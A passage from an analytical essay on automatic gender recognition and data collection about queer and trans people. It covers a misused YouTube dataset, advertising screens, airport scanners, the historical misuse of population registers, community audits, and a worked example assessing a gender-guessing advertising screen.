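Deleting the folder did not remove the other copies. The few recipients who answered Keyes and Austin said that Ricanek had never asked them to destroy theirs. Kayser-Bril writes in *Face recognition data set of trans people still available online* that only one of the 16 recipients felt uneasy and did not use the data. Keyes and Austin mention one who declined, a trans researcher, but many of the others never replied, so more may have declined. Scientific papers still show some of the faces before and after transition.

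One of the people pictured, Danielle, told The Verge that nobody had contacted her. She did not hide that she was trans, but she said the collection "feels like a violation of privacy". Keyes and Austin reconstructed 29 of the videos from links almost ten years old, and found names or contact details in 17 cases. They notified seven people, none of whom replied. Even if the team had shared only links, anyone who received them could have identified many of the people in the videos.

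### Screens, ticket machines, apps and airport scanners

Passers-by may never learn that an advertising screen has classified them. One person Hamidi and colleagues interviewed recalled an electronic billboard that crashed and revealed a program estimating the age and gender of people in front of the screen. In 2018, the company ViaQuatro put advertising screens with cameras on metro platform doors in São Paulo to estimate passengers' gender, age and emotions. A consumer group sued, and in 2021 a court ordered ViaQuatro to pay 100,000 reais.

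A wrong guess can also cost a person money. In March 2019, some ticket machines in Berlin used gender recognition to give women a discount, according to VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software*. A woman misclassified as a man would have had to pay more or contest the result. An essay by OpenGlobalRights describes a bank accusing a trans customer of fraud because its voice software did not classify the caller's voice as "male" enough to match the bank's records. The writer greatly overstates the problem by calling this a universal experience among trans people, but a bank that compares voices with recorded genders will misjudge some trans customers.

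Giggle for Girls, an Australian social app for women, asked new users for a selfie and used software to check that they looked female. In 2021 the software accepted Roxanne Tickle, a trans woman. Some months later the company reviewed her selfie and removed her. In August 2024 the Federal Court of Australia ruled that this was unlawful indirect discrimination and awarded Tickle 10,000 Australian dollars. Giggle appealed. The software had classified Tickle as she wanted, so greater accuracy would not have helped her.

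Officers at American airports used to decide each passenger's gender by pressing a pink or blue button before a body scan. The scanner then compared the passenger with a typical male or female body. If an officer pressed the button for a woman, the scanner could flag a trans woman's genitals as a hidden object, and officers would then search her. ProPublica reported in 2019 that about 5% of civil rights complaints to the Transportation Security Administration concerned the screening of trans people, who make up around 1% of the population or less. In 2023 the agency began installing software that works without the buttons and can find hidden objects without information about a passenger's gender.

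### More labels, or no guessing

Adding a label such as "non-binary" would at least let a program correctly classify people it now always gets wrong, and let a test count the mistakes. Extra options work well on a form, where people choose for themselves, but badly in software that classifies faces, because non-binary people have no look in common. A classifier would probably learn a stereotype, such as dyed hair, and apply it to everyone. One technologist whom Hamidi and colleagues interviewed rejected the idea because appearance does not reveal gender with any accuracy, however many categories there are.

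The training data would also be a problem. A developer would need thousands of labelled pictures of trans and non-binary people, a much larger version of the YouTube dataset, preferably collected with consent. If the resulting program could reliably pick out trans people, a hostile government's police could use it to find them.

A more modest change is for classifiers to describe the picture instead of the person. Clarifai's classifier returned "masculine" or "feminine" under the heading "gender appearance". According to University of Colorado Boulder's *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019), Scheuerman and his co-authors would prefer companies to drop gender and use specific labels such as "long hair" or "make-up". Using these labels is more honest because anybody can check them against the picture. But a shop could still count everyone with long hair and make-up as a woman,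 which would be guessing gender again with a cruder method.

The other remedy is to stop software from guessing gender at all. Keyes argues that lowering the error rate is not enough, because the remaining errors would still fall mostly on trans people, who are already misgendered nearly everywhere else. OpenGlobalRights suggests a total ban as one possible law. Hamidi and colleagues instead recommend that designers leave gender out where they don't need it and, where they do, tell people it is being used, let them opt out and let them state their own gender. *Rebuilding Trust* (Ashwin, Agnew and colleagues, 2021) would allow gender as a category only for a specific purpose that users have agreed to, and would then rely on what people say about themselves.

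The best argument for keeping gender labels is that researchers need them to find bias. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial gender classifiers misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. They needed to label the test pictures by gender and skin type to discover this. The result also led to improvements, and when Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test, IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by about half.

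A tester can label pictures by gender even if the finished product never guesses anyone's gender. A company that wants to know whether its face-recognition locks work as well for trans women as for other people can pay volunteers, ask their gender and count how often the locks fail. Such a sample would be small and might miss people who are afraid to come forward, but its labels would be better than a stranger's guesses.

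Guessing someone's gender is harder to avoid when nobody can ask them. The Geena Davis Institute, which studies women's roles in film, has used face software to measure how long men and women appear on screen. Its results are averages over many films, so a few mistakes change little and harm no actor. An exception for such statistics seems reasonable if nobody keeps the individual guesses. But a shop could claim the same exception for counting its customers, who, unlike actors, have not chosen to be filmed.

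EU law does not ban automatic gender recognition outright. The AI Act's ban on inferring sensitive traits from biometric data covers sexual orientation but not gender. Gender classifiers probably count as "high-risk" systems, because they sort people by a characteristic that discrimination law protects. The Act also requires operators to tell people when a system is categorising them from biometric data, except in some police uses.

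## How the history is used to assess a new system, and how well the argument holds

Researchers who object to gender recognition, or to software that guesses sexual orientation, often point out that queer people have historical reasons to distrust such systems. They rarely explain why a police list from 1934 should affect how we judge a phone sensor today. That connection needs an argument, because a police force that wants to arrest gay men and a company that wants to sell razors have different aims and powers.

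### What the papers take from the past

Ovalle and colleagues, who oppose guessing gender from a phone's movements, place their concerns against a "historical backdrop of marginalization, surveillance, harassment, discrimination, and violence". Their section on "histories of harm" mostly discusses AI studies from the preceding few years and gives past criminalisation one sentence. Their case rests instead on present conditions in the United States, where people can lose their jobs if they are outed and privacy law has large gaps.

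Tomasev and colleagues cite Britain's law against "materials promoting homosexuality", which lasted from the late 1980s until 2003, as an example of censorship, and they say that predicting sexuality from genes echoes eugenics. They also infer a "substantial risk" of unfair AI from queer people's past oppression and present difficulties, but they don't explain the steps in that inference.

Queer in AI, a volunteer-run organisation of queer researchers, has published several papers on the subject. Ashwin and colleagues wrote for the group that companies and governments have "long and painful histories" of excluding people, but their examples date from 2015 to 2021 and concern software that mislabelled Black people. Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023), in *Queer In AI*, are more specific, mentioning the medical profession's slow response to AIDS and the American Psychiatric Association's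 classification of homosexuality as a mental illness until 1973. They conclude that queer people should take part in science, because a profession that included them might have saved lives. This conclusion is reasonable but has little to do with surveillance through lists or cameras.

Stark and Hutson (2022) make the longest historical argument in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, which concerns pseudoscience rather than police. They begin with Johann Kaspar Lavater, an eighteenth-century Swiss theologian who catalogued facial features as signs of character, and Franz Josef Gall, who claimed in 1798 that the skull showed the strength of each mental faculty. The statistician Francis Galton later combined photographs of people charged with crimes, hoping that a typical criminal face would appear, but none did. In the 1870s the American phrenologist Lorenzo Fowler recommended reading heads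 as a way to choose a spouse. Stark and Hutson compare these practices with software now used in hiring, policing and dating. Their example for sexuality is Wang and Kosinski's study of dating photographs.

At least four arguments run together in these papers. They have different premises, so an objection that defeats one may not touch the others.

### Data can outlast the purpose they were collected for

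An organisation may keep a record for decades. In that time the law may change, or somebody else may take control of it. If the record names people, the new holder can use it against them, whatever the original collector intended.

The best evidence for this comes from population registers. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) lists ten cases in which officials misused population data in a major human rights abuse or tried to build a system that would have invited such misuse. In 1938 the head of Dutch statistics described a new register that would follow each person "from cradle to grave" and simplify local government. Germany invaded two years later. By early 1941 J. L. Lentz, who ran the register, had adapted it to create special registers of Jews and Roma, which helped the authorities find people for deportation. About 73% of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40% in Belgium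 and 25% in France.

Those countries differed in many ways besides their registers. A better comparison is within the Netherlands, where Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere had a lower death rate than Dutch Jews. Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that the refugees avoided registering. The refugees may also have been quicker to hide because they had already fled the Nazis once, but their lower death rate is still striking given that they had fewer local friends.

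Cases like these are famous because they ended terribly. Seltzer and Anderson looked for abuses, and they warn that the cases studied so far may not be representative. Nobody has counted the registers that officials kept without harming anyone, so we cannot use this history to estimate how likely a new database is to be misused.

Comparing two databases can still help. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a hostile government takes power. A record kept for 50 years then has about a 39% chance of coming under such a government's control, while a record kept for 21 days, like PatronScan's ordinary records in California, has about a 0.06% chance. If the true figure is 0.1% a year, the chances fall to about 5% and 0.006%, but the record kept for 50 years is still hundreds of times more likely to be exposed. Deleting data early reduces the risk whatever the true figure is.

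Another objection is that registers did little harm until hostile officials used them to enforce hostile laws. This is true of the Berlin police lists before 1933. But a government can change a law faster than an organisation can find and delete every copy of its records. Courts can also apply a new law to earlier acts, as German courts did in 1935 with the new Paragraph 175.

The officials who handle the data may not be especially hostile either. Seltzer and Anderson found that, in the twentieth-century cases they studied, ambition and professional enthusiasm explained the statisticians' conduct better than ideology, patriotism or fear. The US Census Bureau published its first special figures on Japanese Americans two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. It later gave the army maps showing how many lived on each city block and sent a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to help with the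 internment. The bureau's director had already said he was willing to ignore the confidentiality of the census when Congress suspended it in 1942. In 2001 there was no firm evidence that the bureau had handed over names, but Seltzer and Anderson later found documents showing that it did so in 1943 for people in the Washington area. The internment required a hostile policy, but the staff who carried it out did not have to hate Japanese Americans.

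Denunciation is a harder objection to the argument from old data, because German police often needed a neighbour's letter before they could use a list. Deleting the lists would not have stopped the arrests, though it would have made it harder for police to trace one man's friends. The Dutch register was more dangerous than the pink lists because it covered nearly everyone and recorded their religion. The argument is therefore strongest for complete, official records, such as Germany's new fields for earlier sex entries, and weaker for an incomplete list of people who once visited a bar.

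### Past attempts to read sexuality from the body failed

Stark and Hutson's core argument is that doctors, phrenologists and security services repeatedly claimed to read inner traits from people's bodies and failed, so a company that makes the same claim with a camera will probably fail too. This assumes that the old attempts did fail and that the new software is the same kind of attempt.

The old tests did not reliably identify unwilling people. But Stark and Hutson go too far when they write that the technologies they criticise are "no better at prediction than random number generators or hand-coded scoring", because two replications found that classifiers can beat chance on dating photographs.

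The new software is also probably not all of the same kind. Stark and Hutson define physiognomic AI as software that uses physical or behavioural characteristics to infer or rank people's bodies, character, abilities, legally protected traits or future. They include even programs that detect faces in a picture, because this involves a judgement about what counts as a face. They expect the objection that their definition groups harmless tools with dangerous ones, and they accept it, but reply that many common technologies implicitly rely on physiognomic ideas. But phone cameras that detect faces in order to focus work very well, and the failure of phrenology gave no reason to expect that they wouldn't.

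A more modest version of the argument holds up better. Many earlier testers were confident in their methods and still made mistakes, such as relying on labels from the police, so anyone selling a new test for sexual orientation should have to show that it avoids those mistakes.

Stark and Hutson argue that more data could not fix physiognomic AI, because judging character from appearance is both impossible and unjust, and because collecting the data would require much more surveillance. For sexual orientation, the injustice is the better objection, because it would apply even if the software were accurate.

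They also describe a little-known legal precedent. American states and towns restricted phrenology along with fortune-telling, and an ordinance in Azusa, California, forbids practising phrenology for money. Such laws mainly protected customers from paying for nonsense. Someone classified by a shop's camera has not asked for a reading, so there may be a stronger case for regulating the camera. But lawmakers would have to justify that regulation on grounds other than fraud.

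### Automation removes work that used to limit persecution

Finding queer people used to take a lot of work. Detectives sat in bars all evening, and FBI supervisors underlined names by hand. If that effort kept persecution small, software that does the same work in seconds could make it much larger. Tomasev and colleagues make a similar argument, saying that campaigns to out people have so far been fairly small and that face recognition could identify people in recordings from queer nightclubs and protests.

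Officials saved this kind of labour long before computers. Seltzer and Anderson quote a memoir about the San Carlos reservation in Arizona, where from 1884 every Native American man had to wear a numbered brass tag. An officer investigating deer poaching walked down a line of men, read the tags and picked out the suspects without saying a word. With the tags and a book of records, he did not have to learn anyone's name.

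The argument rests on the doubtful premise that labour was the main limit on persecution. Convictions under Paragraph 175 rose sharply in the 1930s without computers, because the German government wanted more of them. Denouncers also did much of the police's work for them. Software would have saved the police little of that work, though it could replace denouncers in a country where neighbours no longer report one another.

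Software may also just move the work to later stages of policing. If a face classifier flags 2,300 people in a town of 10,000, and the police can search 20 phones a day, the searches will take 115 days, and officers will then need evidence, cells and judges.

The argument is much stronger when software can also impose the penalty. A social media company can delete an account automatically, and an employer's program can reject an application before anyone reads it. Kansas cancelled trans people's driver's licences using only its own records and a batch of letters. None of this requires an official to meet the person, and a reluctant official may never have a chance to refuse.

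### Being classified can harm people without any later misuse

A classification system can hurt people on its first day, even when it works as its operator intended. This argument assumes that a label can cause distress or loss, and that queer people receive wrong or unwanted labels more often than others. It does not assume a hostile government, so the objections about laws and denunciation do not apply to it.

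Tomasev and colleagues describe a program for detecting abusive language that routinely rated drag queens' posts just as offensive as white supremacists' posts. It also treated words such as "gay" and "lesbian" as signs of abuse. A platform that used it to protect queer people could end up removing their posts. Ovalle and colleagues give the milder example of a trans man who sees advertisements for dresses because a platform has labelled him female.

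The psychiatric classification of homosexuality as a disorder, which ended in 1973, is a better precedent for this argument than the pink lists. Psychiatrists applied the label openly and for its intended purpose, often believing they were helping, and it added greatly to the stigma.

The harm a label does depends on what follows from it and on whether the person can correct it. Everyone sees badly chosen advertisements, and most people can ignore them, but it is harder to ignore having a post deleted or being questioned by a guard in a changing room. Evidence of serious harm is limited. Ovalle and colleagues call the effects of algorithmic bias on queer people "understudied", and the trans people whom Hamidi and colleagues interviewed about gender recognition had to imagine being classified.

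### What community audits find

An average accuracy figure can hide harms of this kind, so some researchers ask the people affected to look for them. Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, report on a 90-minute workshop that Queer in AI held at EurIPS, a European AI conference, in 2025. Sixteen queer participants with technical backgrounds worked in groups of four. Each group had 30 minutes to examine one type of system:

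- a therapy chatbot for queer young people
- a free chatbot that uses what people tell it to choose advertisements
- a program that removes sexual images from social media
- a project that pays workers to label hateful posts

The participants sorted the harms into four kinds: what a system shows people, what behaviour it encourages, whom it connects or separates, and what terms people must accept. Researchers originally devised this scheme for children's use of the internet.

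The group that examined the advertising chatbot worried that it would exploit what people told it about coming out. The paper adds that targeted advertising can promote conversion therapy. The group that examined the therapy chatbot thought it might keep young people from seeking professional help, but acknowledged that the risk could be worth taking for someone with no safe therapist nearby. All four groups traced problems to how developers had defined the task and collected the data.

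Pranav and colleagues mention history only in passing. They acknowledge that they cannot show the workshop found anything a standard audit would have missed, because they did not have ordinary auditors examine the same systems. They also suspect that the shared worksheet steered the groups towards similar conclusions. Much of their results section supports the participants' points with published studies, which makes it hard to tell what the workshop itself added.

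A comparison would not be very expensive. The organisers could give the same descriptions to equally experienced auditors who are not queer, then ask independent judges to rate every harm without knowing which group suggested it. If the queer groups found more of the harms that the judges considered serious, that would be evidence for the method.

*Bound by the Bounty* (Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier Queer in AI workshop where nine teams discussed "bias bounties", in which a company invites the public to find biased results and scores the findings by its own rules. Seven teams talked about algorithms misrepresenting queer people, and six about the risks of taking part. One team thought it better for people to state their own gender than for companies to infer it. Another warned that a clothing website that asks for gender may imply that clothes are gendered. Dennler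 and colleagues conclude that communities should own such bounties and be able to reject a system altogether. This is useful because a company that accepts only reports of errors gives people no way to argue that its product should not exist.

Workshops like these are a good way to find questions that engineers have not thought of, but they cannot show how often a harm occurs. People who can attend an AI conference may also not notice what would worry a trans teenager in a small town.

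### The case for collecting data

The simplest way to stop people misusing a record is not to create it. Soon after the Second World War, the Dutch authorities removed religion from the census and the population register. Seltzer and Anderson call this approach the ultimate safeguard but point out that nobody can know which fields a future persecutor will want. They quote a 1978 French law that restricted computer records of race, religion, political opinions and union membership, but the quoted passage does not mention sexuality.

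Leaving out data to protect people can also hurt them. Tomasev and colleagues describe a program that predicts who will contract HIV, so that doctors can offer them preventive medicine. When its developers tested it, it found 46.4% of the future cases among men and none among women. They could discover this because the records gave each patient's sex. Medical datasets often leave out sexual orientation and gender identity, which makes the same check impossible for bisexual or trans patients.

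Discrimination is also hard to study without data on sexual orientation. One study that Tomasev and colleagues cite found that American laws against employment discrimination raised gay men's hourly wages by 2.7% on average but reduced lesbians' employment by 1.7%. Without such data, legislators might have assumed that the laws had helped both groups.

Queer in AI also collects data. The *Queer In AI* paper criticises the US National Science Foundation for delaying questions about sexual orientation and gender identity, and reports the group's own survey of 252 members. In the survey, 77% said a lack of community had been an obstacle in their careers. The published table omits exact numbers for answers given by fewer than four people, so that readers cannot identify individuals. Kevin Guyan argues in *Queer Data* (2022) that data about queer people should be used to improve their lives, and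 that counting them does not do this by itself.

Much of the conflict goes away when researchers need totals rather than names. Seltzer and Anderson recommend surveying a sample because a sample is of little use for finding everyone in a group. Suppose 5% of a country's 10 million people are queer. A random survey of 20,000 people would include about 1,000 of them, enough to estimate to within about three percentage points what share have been refused medical care. If someone stole the survey with the names attached, it would expose about 1,000 of the country's 500,000 queer people, or 0.2%, while a stolen full register would expose all of them.

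Sampling works less well for small groups. If 1% of the population is trans, the same survey would include only about 200 trans people, and the margin of error would be about seven points. Sampling also doesn't help a doctor, who needs to know about an individual patient. Patients can tell their own doctor, but the hospital does not have to copy the information into other systems.

Tomasev and colleagues describe training methods that let developers improve a program's results for whichever people it currently serves worst, without recording who those people are. These methods may help queer people, but nobody can confirm that unless at least some volunteers state their orientation or gender.

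Some researchers have instead tried to fill gaps in the data by inferring patients' orientation or gender identity from doctors' notes. Tomasev and colleagues warn that this could out patients who never chose to tell anyone. The need for better data is a good reason to ask people about themselves under safe conditions, but not to guess.

### A worked example: an advertising screen that guesses gender

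Suppose a company wants to put advertising screens in a shopping centre. Each screen has a camera and software that guesses whether the viewer is a man or a woman and shows an advertisement for razors or mascara accordingly. The company stores the time, the screen's number and the guess, and says it deletes the picture immediately. The arguments above lead to some questions to ask before the company installs the screens.

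| Question | Reassuring answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| What would you lose by leaving the guess out? | "We tested it, and here are the figures" | "We haven't tried" |
| What do you keep, and for how long? | Hourly totals | Measurements of each face |
| Who could obtain the records or change the software? | The centre, with outside checks | A supplier nobody supervises |
| What work would it save a hostile official? | Almost none | Identifying everyone who walks past |
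| Whom does it get wrong, and what happens to them? | They see a dull advertisement | A guard stops them |
| Did the people it might harm test it, and could they reject it? | Yes, before launch | "They can complain afterwards" |

Suppose 10,000 people view the screen: 4,920 women and 4,920 men who are not trans, 50 trans women, 50 trans men and 60 non-binary people. At the average error rates in the 2019 audit, the software would misclassify about 202 of the 9,840 men and women who are not trans (2%) and about 81 of the 160 trans and non-binary people (about half), including all 60 non-binary people.

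For most of these people the result is an irrelevant advertisement. It could be worse for a trans woman with colleagues who do not know she is trans, if the screen switches to an advertisement for razors as she walks up to it. She cannot correct the screen, and she may not know that it has a camera. This harm is real but usually small, and much less serious than an alarm at a changing room.

A company's promise to delete pictures needs checking. Stark and Hutson cite Cadillac Fairview, a Canadian company that had cameras inside the information kiosks at its shopping centres and used software to estimate shoppers' age and gender. In October 2020 Canada's privacy commissioner announced that the company had collected five million images without shoppers' knowledge. The company had deleted the pictures, but a supplier had kept numerical descriptions of the faces, which the company said it did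 not know about. An assessor should therefore inspect what the software stores, including on the supplier's computers.

If the invented company keeps only a time, a screen number and a guess, its records would be almost useless to a persecutor. "Screen 12, 14:05, male" does not name anyone or show that anyone is trans, so comparing these records with the pink lists would be a mistake.

The cameras are more worrying than the records, because a software update could add face recognition. Suppose that a government punishes people for "posing as" another sex and does not let trans people change their documents. Its police could identify each viewer and flag those whose guessed gender differs from the sex on their documents. With the same crowd and error rates, and leaving out the non-binary viewers, they would flag about 281 people. About 79 of them (28%) would be trans, although trans women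 and trans men make up only 1% of the crowd. More accurate software would make this list more accurate, because it would more often classify a trans woman as a woman. Improving the classifier would therefore reduce the everyday harm of misgendering and increase the danger under such a government.

How likely that is depends on the country, and a shopping centre in Toronto has much less reason to worry than one in Kuala Lumpur. But the guess brings so little benefit that even a small risk counts against it. The screen could show both advertisements in turn, or advertise mascara outside the cosmetics shop. The company also cannot claim that its data would help queer people, because software that guesses gender from appearance cannot show how a shop treats trans people.

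The company should run the screens for a month without the guess and compare sales. If the difference is small, it should leave the guess out and count the people who stop with a sensor that has no camera. If the difference is large and the company still wants the guess, it should first pay trans and non-binary volunteers to test the screens, process the pictures inside each screen and keep only hourly totals. It should also put up a clear notice and have an outside engineer check every software update.
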